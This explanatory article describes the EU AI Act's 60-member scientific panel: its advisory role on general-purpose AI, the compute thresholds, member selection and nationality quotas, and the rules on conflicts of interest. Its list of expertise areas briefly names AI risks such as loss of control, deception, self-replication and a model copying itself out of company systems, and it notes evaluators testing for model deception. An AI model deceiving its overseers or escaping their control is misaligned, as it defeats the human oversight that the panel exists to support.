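# The EU AI Act's scientific panel of 60 experts and its role in overseeing general-purpose AI

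## What is the EU's scientific panel on AI, and which rules does it help enforce?

The scientific panel of independent experts is an advisory body of the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, especially its rules for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The panel advises the Commission, which decides, through its AI Office, whether to demand information from the companies that develop these models, place a model in a stricter legal category or fine a company.

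*Article 68*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the panel's tasks. The experts warn the AI Office about possible systemic risks, help develop tests of what models can do, and advise on how to classify models under the Act. They also help national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in each member state, when asked. The Act treats every mention of the AI Office as a mention of the Commission, so in law the panel advises the institution that selected its members.

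### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and have not yet reached the market.

That wording contains no number, so the Commission has set an indicative threshold in guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total used in training is the model's training compute. Developers typically use about 10^23 operations to train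 a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns) on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Placing a model on the market includes offering it for download, through a cloud service or through an interface for other companies' software. It can also include purely internal use, if the model runs a process that is essential to a service for customers or that affects the rights of people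 in the EU. Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that AI companies cannot assume that a model they never release is outside the law.

These duties mostly don't apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, that threshold is 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even then, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

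### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.

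The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter this category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the amount that indicates a model is general-purpose. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

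Recital 111, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, describes compute as one of several relevant approximations of a model's abilities. It also states that people may understand those abilities better only after the model's release. A developer can, however, count operations before release. The count includes everything that makes the model more capable before deployment, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

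A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. In that notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* page puts the burden of proof on the provider. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waits for an answer before complying takes a legal risk.

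Designation works the other way round, with the Commission making the case. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its test results, autonomy and access to tools;
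- its reach in the EU market;
- its number of registered end users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Market impact is only one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to weigh them together. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The 10^25 threshold did not change in 2026. It remains in the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and was still on the Commission's website in late November. Pressure to change the threshold began before the panel existed. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the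 burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the panel, was among the experts who favoured a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The critics have a point. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, but the 10^25 threshold is a fixed number from 2023. As the leading models improve, more models will exceed the threshold without being close to the most advanced, and better training methods will let others come close with less compute. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require reopening the whole law, and it must do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the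 art. The panel's tasks include advising on classification. If the Commission raised the threshold, designation would matter more for the models that fell below it, and so would the panel's alerts.

### What providers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and provide it to the AI Office on request. It must give separate documents explaining the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build the model into their own products. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including recognising when rights holders have reserved their works against use. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, which is the only one of the four meant for the general public.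 Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Providers of open-source models have fewer obligations. If anyone can use, modify and distribute a model freely, and the provider has published its parameters and architecture, the provider does not have to prepare the two sets of documents or appoint a representative. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

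Providers of systemic-risk models owe four more things under *Article 55*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- **Risk mitigation.** They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise while the model is still in development.
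- **Incident reporting.** They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- **Cybersecurity.** They must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, for instance against theft.

Most of the panel's expertise applies to this second group of duties, which are also harder to check. An official can see whether a company has published a training summary, but it takes technical judgement to decide whether its adversarial testing reflects the state of the art, and Article 55 does not specify a particular test or an acceptable level of risk.

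### How the Code of Practice fits in

Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments the Commission released in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. One of the Code's commitments covers who inside a company is responsible for this risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published the analysis in October 2026 because providers needed clarification on how to divide the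 four roles.

Signatories also send the AI Office two kinds of document that the Act does not mention. A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report applies the framework to a particular model.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, and explain why those means are adequate.

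Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But they do not get a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company which follows a recognised standard also follows the law. Only harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, provide that presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The AI Office can therefore still find that a signatory has failed to comply with the Act, and it needs technical grounds to do so.

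### When the rules took effect

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not fine them for breaches, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

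The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as AI in certain regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. The panel was therefore formed ten months after those providers' duties began to apply and two months before the Commission could use the enforcement powers the panel advises on.

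### The panel, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum

Two other bodies under the Act are easy to confuse with the panel. Member states use the AI Board to coordinate how they apply the Act. The Advisory Forum gives the Commission and the Board the views of interested groups on the whole Act, including technical standards. It has 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, plus five permanent members, one of which is the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). Non-profit organisations hold 36 of the 174 seats, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*. Companies can sit on the Forum, but the Act requires every member of the scientific panel to be independent of AI providers.

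## Who are the 60 experts, and how were they chosen?

The Commission selected the panel from hundreds of people who answered an open call in the summer of 2025. Most of the 60 members are academics, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission had to give at least 48 seats to nationals of EU member states and three neighbouring countries, normally with at least one seat for each country. Before the Commission announced its choice, an adviser in the European Parliament warned that these quotas could leave too few seats for people who know the most advanced models well.

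### The call for experts

The AI Act requires a scientific panel but leaves most of the details to the Commission. The Commission set them in March 2025 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, a type of secondary law on which a committee of member-state representatives gives its opinion before adoption. The regulation limits the panel to 60 experts, to keep it workable while leaving room for different kinds of knowledge. The Commission sets the exact number for each term after consulting the AI Board, and it chose 60 for the first term.

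The regulation describes the expertise it wants broadly. Members need up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical knowledge of AI or its effects, which can include knowledge of particular industries, fundamental rights and equality. The call for applications was narrower. The Commission opened it on 16 June 2025 with a press release, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and closed it on 14 September. Because the duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect that summer, the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for people who could help enforce them. Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

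- evaluating models' capabilities, tendencies and effects, for example through adversarial testing or human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task;
- methods for assessing risk, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use;
- technical measures that reduce risk, such as safety training, filters and watermarks on AI-generated content;
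- risks from misuse and deployment, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, mass manipulation, discrimination, and loss of control, in which a system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot reliably direct or stop it;
- cyber offence, meaning the use of models to find security flaws and carry out attacks;
- the provider's own security, including the theft of a model's parameters and the possibility that a model copies itself out of the company's systems;
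- emergent risks, which come from a model's own tendencies or new abilities, such as deception, self-replication and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI, which then does the same);
- measuring training compute and checking what companies report about it.

Most of this list concerns the most capable models and how they could cause serious harm. Fundamental rights appear only within other areas, as one kind of assessment in the first and one kind of risk in the fourth. A lawyer or social scientist could still qualify through either, since expertise in one area was enough.

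Candidates also needed professional experience, a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and a proven scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. They had to be independent of AI providers when they applied and throughout their term, but they did not have to be EU citizens. They applied with a statement of motivation of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests. They could also include a statement from a public authority in an EU or neighbouring country vouching for their expertise.

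The Commission's page on the panel does not give the number of applicants. The figure of "hundreds" comes from Kai Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and worked on the technical side of the AI Act negotiations. The Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page, by contrast, reports more than 700 applications for the forum's 174 places, or about four per place.

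Some applicants probably heard of the call through the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who work on serious risks from AI. In the comments on *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, an online forum post, one reader said they had sent the call to people in AI safety across Europe and worried that good candidates might not hear of it in time. The reply mentioned newsletters and informal remarks by AI Office staff, but no organised effort to find candidates in every country. A single comment thread is weak evidence of how the Commission recruited, but it is consistent with the large number of AI safety researchers on the panel.

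More than eight months passed between the deadline and the appointments on 1 June 2026. Members serve a two-year term, which the Commission can renew. The first term runs until about the end of May 2028. Qualified applicants who were not appointed went onto a reserve list that lasts as long as the term. If the Commission dismisses a member who has resigned or no longer meets the conditions, it looks first on this list for a replacement and must aim for continuity in expertise, geography and gender.

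Members serve as individuals and cannot delegate their work. The Commission pays them when the AI Office has requested a task and appointed them to lead or contribute to it. It reimburses travel for other panel activities, but the regulation provides no fee for work that members start themselves.

### How the nationality rules worked out

Under the Implementing Regulation, the panel should have one to three nationals of each EU member state and of each European Free Trade Association (EFTA) country in the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of its 60 members.

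The regulation clearly excludes Swiss experts from the four-fifths, because Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA. Zenner's article includes Switzerland in that share, and the European Commission's press release referred loosely to "EU or EFTA Member States".

The one-to-three rule applies only if a country has applicants who meet the criteria and the Commission can still cover the necessary areas of expertise. The four-fifths rule applies without exception.

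These rules fixed the nationality of only half the panel, with one seat for each of the 30 countries. The Commission could give another 18 seats to second or third nationals of those countries, and the remaining 12 to people from anywhere in the world. The table below counts the members on the Commission's published list by nationality.

| Nationals on the panel | Countries | Members |
|---|---|---|
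| Three each | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two each | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One each | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
| None | Liechtenstein | 0 |
| **All EU and EEA EFTA countries** | | **49** |
| Outside these countries | Canada, United Kingdom and United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |
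| **Total** | | **60** |

The Commission appointed 11 outsiders, one fewer than the four-fifths rule allowed. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and none has more than three.

The panel has at least one expert from every EU and EEA EFTA country except Liechtenstein. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes every country as represented, but that is the general rule rather than the panel's actual membership. The regulation allows the exception if no qualified person from Liechtenstein applied, or if appointing one would have left an area of expertise uncovered. The Commission's page does not explain which of these happened. Liechtenstein has only about 40,000 people, so it may not have had a qualified applicant.

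The rules on gender are weaker. The AI Act calls for fair gender representation, and under the regulation the Commission is to ensure balance as far as possible. In practice, the Commission has to prefer a candidate from the underrepresented gender only when two candidates are equally qualified. There is no minimum share, and the Commission decides when two candidates are equally qualified. Its page on the panel describes this rule but doesn't give the number of women and men, and first names are not a reliable way to count them.

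### Who the members are

The Commission announced the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) and described the group as having experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. The best-known member is Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on neural networks.

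University researchers are the largest group. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, and ELLIS (2026) lists where they work. Alessandro Abate is at Oxford, Maarten de Rijke at the University of Amsterdam and Fredrik Heintz at Linköping University in Sweden. Mario Fritz works at both Saarland University and CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Some of the ten combine a university post with applied or public research. Javier Del Ser also works for TECNALIA, a Spanish applied-research centre, and Sebastian Cygert for NASK, Poland's national research institute for computer networks and cybersecurity.

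Some of the academics work outside computer science. Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard are law professors, Judith Simon works on the ethics of technology, and Jakub Growiec is an economist who studies growth. The panel also has specialists in biological threats, including Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, who are both from outside the EU.

A smaller group comes from independent organisations that test AI models or study how to make them safe. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, and Charlotte Stix has led its governance work. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help. These members have practical experience of the kind of model evaluation the AI Office will have to do. Such organisations often depend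 on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which is one reason the rules on conflicts of interest matter.

Others come from policy and government. Markus Anderljung has worked for years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in the United Kingdom. Emilija Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation, and Halldóra Mogensen was a member of Iceland's parliament. Vincent Lenders, the Swiss member, led the Cyber-Defence Campus, a research centre of the Swiss defence ministry.

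The quotas spread the seats more widely across countries than across institutions. The University of Cambridge reports that three members work at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the long-term effects of AI: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. Two more, Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to belong to it. Hernández-Orallo is also one of the ten ELLIS researchers, so the two networks account for 14 of the 60 members. People who already know each other may find it easier to work together at short notice. They may also share assumptions about which risks matter most, which a limit on nationals per country does not prevent.

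Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is Irish, chairs the panel. Before his current post, he ran another Cambridge institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, a Belgian who has led The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Both come from organisations that work on AI governance and risk, and neither is known mainly for building AI systems.

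The panel's members nominated both the chair and the vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends candidates for the two posts by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. Their terms match the panel's and are renewable once. The Commission must consult the chair before it assigns members to a task. If at least three members want a hearing with outside groups, the chair can also ask the secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, to organise one. The chair and vice-chair already represent the panel elsewhere. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they joined the chair of the AI Board at the Advisory Forum's meeting on 16 November.

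### Did national quotas keep out specialists?

Zenner published his objection on 31 October 2025, after applications had closed. He wrote that governments had used their say over the Implementing Regulation to press the Commission for national quotas. He doubted that every country could supply someone ready for the problems of advanced AI, and named Malta and Cyprus as examples. He argued that earlier European expert groups had produced mixed results because they consisted of generalists who were close to policy discussions but not to the technology.

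He wanted the Commission to use the exception in the one-to-three rule and, beyond that, to choose people for their knowledge of general-purpose models, whatever their nationality. In particular, he asked for evaluators who had found risks in models while working outside the companies that built them. He also wanted members in their 20s and 30s who would do much of the work themselves. He cited the drafting of the Code of Practice, which he thought had succeeded largely because its vice-chairs had practical expertise and worked long hours.

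There is a reasonable case for the quotas too. The AI Act itself requires fair geographical representation, so the Commission would have had to consider nationality even without pressure from governments. The panel's advice can influence decisions that apply in all 27 member states, and a government may accept that advice more readily if its own nationals had a fair chance of a seat. Without quotas, researchers from smaller countries might lose out to candidates from a few famous universities, regardless of ability.

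Another argument is national capacity. In the regulation, the European Commission presents the panel's help for market surveillance authorities as a way to strengthen national enforcement. An expert who speaks a country's language and knows its institutions may be more useful to its officials, especially in a small state with few AI specialists, though the regulation does not require the expert to come from that country.

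Both arguments have limits, because members do not represent their governments and the Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone. ELLIS's announcement describes its researchers as "representing" Italy, Sweden and other countries, which is not their legal role.

Nationality is also a poor guide to where experts work. At least four of the EU nationals on the panel work at British universities: Abate at Oxford, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo at Cambridge. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* names three members with links to that German institute, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin. All three count as non-EU experts because they are nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China. If the aim is to build capacity inside the EU, a rule based on where people work would serve it better than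 one based on citizenship.

The membership gives Zenner's warning only limited support. The Commission did not follow his advice on the exception, or at most used the exception for Liechtenstein, and both Malta and Cyprus have a member. Yet the panel includes the kind of people he asked for, and several of them count towards the European quota, including Hobbhahn (German), Stix (Austrian) and Wijk (Swedish). The panel also includes Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired working groups on the Code of Practice, and Anderljung and Castets-Renard, who were vice-chairs. The eight areas in the call probably helped, since they steered the Commission towards people who work on general-purpose models.

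The minimum of one national per country is most likely to have affected the choice of experts from the 16 countries with a single member. Those experts hold about a quarter of the seats, and some would probably have been chosen anyway. Ireland's only member, for example, chairs the panel. Stojmenova Duh and Mogensen come closest to the profiles Zenner worried about, since both have worked in national politics, although Stojmenova Duh is also a professor of electrical engineering. A panel that advises public authorities has some use for people who know how governments work. The minimum would have weakened the panel more if many of the single seats had gone to people who cannot judge technical evidence about the most advanced models.

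The limit of three experts per country may have excluded more specialists than the minimum did. Seven countries reached it, including France and Germany, which have large AI research communities. A fourth German candidate, however well qualified, would normally have gone onto the reserve list. The four-fifths rule probably mattered less, because the Commission did not give outsiders every seat it could have. It came close, though, so the rule may still have influenced the selection.

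A firm answer would require comparing the members with the qualified applicants the Commission turned down. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish the names, CVs and declarations of the people appointed, but not those of people on the reserve list.

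## How independent are the experts from AI companies and from the Commission?

Panel members may not work for an AI company during their two-year term. They may have worked for one before, and research funding or shares do not automatically disqualify them. The Commission judges such interests case by case. It also assigns the panel's tasks, provides its secretariat and has to agree to its rules of procedure, but members can start work on a warning about a model without the Commission's permission.

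### The legal test

Article 68(2) of the AI Act requires each expert to demonstrate independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a finished product, so the rule covers many companies that the panel does not help to supervise, such as a firm that sells hiring software built on someone else's model.

The Commission defined independence more precisely in Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation. During their term, an expert must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

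Without the final phrase, the rule would cover every contract with a provider and, read literally, exclude anyone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription. It could also exclude professors whose own university has released an AI system, because a provider does not have to be a company. The phrase avoids such results but makes the rule less certain, since someone, in practice the Commission, has to decide which contracts could affect an expert's judgement. The Commission's call for applications left the phrase out and excluded anyone with any employment or contract with a provider, but the regulation is the binding text.

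An earlier draft of the regulation was stricter. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, commented on it during a public consultation in late 2024. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes two provisions that the final regulation lacks. One barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, and the other made "absence of conflict of interest" a condition of selection. Owning shares in an AI company would have disqualified an expert under the draft, whereas the final text requires the expert to declare the shares and the Commission to assess them. ICCL wanted the Commission to go further than the draft and reject anyone whose declaration revealed a conflict.

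*AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported significant changes to the rules on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency when the Commission adopted the regulation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal publisher's summary, notes that the new test does not expressly count work for think tanks or rights holders against an expert. Rights holders, such as publishers, may be in dispute with AI companies over training data. The test therefore guards against bias in favour of AI companies more than bias against them, although experts must still declare both kinds of interest.

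The independence test applies only during a member's term. The regulation sets no waiting period between leaving an AI company and joining the panel, or before a former member can take a job at an AI company. But members must report upcoming as well as current activities, so a job that a member accepts while still on the panel should appear in an updated declaration.

### What members have to declare

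Every applicant had to complete a declaration of interests, and the Commission rejected incomplete forms under the terms of the call. The form defines a conflict of interest as any situation where an interest may compromise a person's ability to advise independently, or where others could reasonably think it may.

| Type of interest | What the expert must declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employment, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation | Past five years |
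| Decision-making | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body | Past five years |
| Research support | Grants, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support for the expert or the expert's research institution | Past five years |
| Investments | A stake of more than €10,000 in one company, or one with at least 5% of the votes | Current |
| Intellectual property | Patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
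| Public positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process, and posts in which the expert represented interests | Past five years for opinions and testimony |
| Close family | Interests of a spouse or registered partner, children or parents that could seem to undermine the expert's independence | No set period |

Most of these questions concern any organisation with an interest in the panel's field, including non-profits and public bodies. The last question is open-ended and covers anything else that could seem to undermine the expert's independence.

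The answers can overstate or understate an expert's interests. The question on research support also covers money that went to the expert's institution, so at a large university a "yes" may refer to a colleague's grant. The investment question can miss holdings because its financial threshold applies to each company separately. An expert with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would not have to list any of them under that question, unless one of the stakes carried 5% of the votes. An expert who left an AI company six years ago but kept €50,000 of its shares would have to declare the shares but not the old job.

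Commission officials review each declaration and decide whether a declared interest should limit what a member can do. The AI Office also checks public information, such as an applicant's publications. If officials find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the person or appoint them with restrictions. A restricted member may have to stay out of certain meetings, leave the drafting of an opinion to others, or abstain from a discussion and vote. Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change.

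The Commission publishes members' declarations of interests for as long as they serve. According to its privacy notice, this lets the public examine those interests. The Commission also takes technical steps to keep the declarations out of search results, which protects relatives named in them but makes the documents harder to find.

### Do ties to AI companies disqualify good advisers?

Experts who work for independent evaluators may have indirect financial ties to AI companies. If an AI company paid an organisation such as Apollo Research or METR, where some panel members have worked, to test a model before release, the organisation would have a contract with the company but its employees would not. Article 10 refers to the expert's own employment and contracts, so on a literal reading an employee could join the panel even if the company supplied much of the organisation's income. The declaration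 should reveal the link, and it would then be up to the Commission to decide whether that person could advise on the company's models.

Evaluators might also hesitate to criticise a company because they need access to its unreleased models. The form's question about non-monetary research support could cover such access, depending on how the expert and the Commission interpret it.

A panel member's employer is not enough to establish whether the member is independent. Mantas Mazeika is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, according to CAIS's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Three other members work at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre. Neither employer sells access to a leading commercial model, but that does not show whether these members have relevant grants, shares or family ties. A past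 job at an AI company is a reason to check for remaining links, such as shares, but it is not evidence that the person's advice is biased.

The AI Office has described independence more broadly for a different group, the outside evaluators that providers use to test their systemic-risk models. It discussed a proposed scoring system with 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, states that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The document does not bind the panel, and the AI Office may revise it. But it addresses an organisation's dependence on a provider, which Article 10 leaves to the declarations and the Commission's assessment.

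ICCL thinks case-by-case assessment is the wrong approach. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. In ICCL's view, this means the Commission cannot manage conflicts of interest and has to eliminate them. The letter also warns that companies could have the Commission's decisions overturned in court if the panel that advised on them was not objectively impartial. It cites a successful challenge in a case about medicines, *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (March 2024).

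The legal warning is the stronger part of ICCL's letter. A company facing a large fine has a strong reason to look for conflicts of interest among the advisers, and a single one might be enough to put a sound decision at risk. ICCL is less convincing on how easily the Commission could avoid such conflicts. It quotes a US official who found truly neutral academic experts "increasingly rare" in many fields, yet predicts that the Commission will have no difficulty assembling an excellent and impartial panel. As a fallback, ICCL suggested placing experts with conflicts on the Advisory Forum, where they could contribute their views but would not have the panel's role in enforcement.

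Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who opposed national quotas, took a more relaxed view of industry ties. He said the best people in AI often have links to companies through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (adversarial testing). He considered this acceptable if a decent number of members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. The final rules are stricter on one point, since a member's own red-teaming contract with a provider would probably fail the Article 10 test if it continued into the member's term.

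His argument works better for decisions by the whole panel than for tasks given to a few members. One biased member has little influence on a vote of 60 people. For a smaller task, however, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. If one of those three has a tie to the company concerned, the other 57 members may have little chance to correct the result.

Asking a panel member with a conflict of interest to step aside removes the conflict, but the AI Office could lose its best-informed advisers on a company just when it begins to investigate that company. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and a specialist may have links to several of them. A complete ban on ties would make this loss permanent, so managing conflicts seems the better choice for a panel that needs recent, practical knowledge of these models. This approach is credible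 only if outsiders can check how the Commission does this.

Outsiders can currently check only part of the experts' independence. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish members' declarations of interests, but not the Commission's conclusions about them or any restrictions it imposes. This already matters for work involving OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a news article from November 2026, reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies. It does not name the members involved or mention whether any recused themselves.

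### How much control the Commission has

Article 68(4) of the AI Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, bars panel members from taking instructions, with no exception for the Commission. Commission officials may ask the panel for an opinion, but they may not tell members what to conclude. They still have considerable influence over which questions the panel works on and who answers them.

The Commission influences the panel partly through appointments. It chooses the members and decides whether to renew their terms. Article 5 of the regulation also leaves the appointment of the chair to the Commission, although LexisNexis reported that the choice no longer needed the Commission's endorsement. By contrast, members of the Advisory Forum elect their own co-chairs, according to the Commission.

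The possibility of a second term might make some members reluctant to criticise the Commission. Dismissal is a more limited threat. Under the regulation, the Commission can dismiss members who resign, lose their independence or break their duty of confidentiality. The call for applications added a vaguer ground, which is that a member can no longer contribute effectively to the panel's deliberations. Neither text lists disagreement with the Commission as a reason for dismissal.

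The secretariat, which the AI Office shares with the Joint Research Centre, organises the panel's work, checks that members follow the rules, and identifies and manages conflicts of interest. The AI Office therefore receives the panel's advice and also helps decide which members have conflicts that should prevent them from giving it. Nothing suggests that officials have misused this position, but if they asked a critical member to stand aside, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the conflict was genuine.

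When the Commission chooses a rapporteur and contributors, it considers their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and any security concerns. Members can express an interest in a task, and the Commission must consult them before appointing them. The regulation's preamble describes the chair and the secretariat as making these appointments together, but the binding article gives the chair only a right to be consulted.

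National authorities that want the panel's help must also go through the AI Office. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, considering the panel's capacity and whether all member states have fair access to it. If the office refuses, it must tell the authority why.

The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure, and the panel adopts them by simple majority, but only with the secretariat's agreement. Neither can impose rules on the other, although the secretariat has the advantage of writing the first version. The rules must cover how members carry out tasks, protect confidential information and vote, including by silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The panel and the secretariat must review the rules at least every two years.

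The Commission has good reasons to play a large role. The panel's members have other jobs, and someone has to coordinate them and protect the company secrets they may see. The Commission is also legally responsible for the decisions that follow. The regulation addresses the risk that a member becomes too involved in the Commission's own work. If the Commission appoints a member to test a model on its behalf, it must consider whether this could affect the member's impartiality in a task already under way for the panel. If so, it must give the panel task to someone else.

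### What members can do on their own

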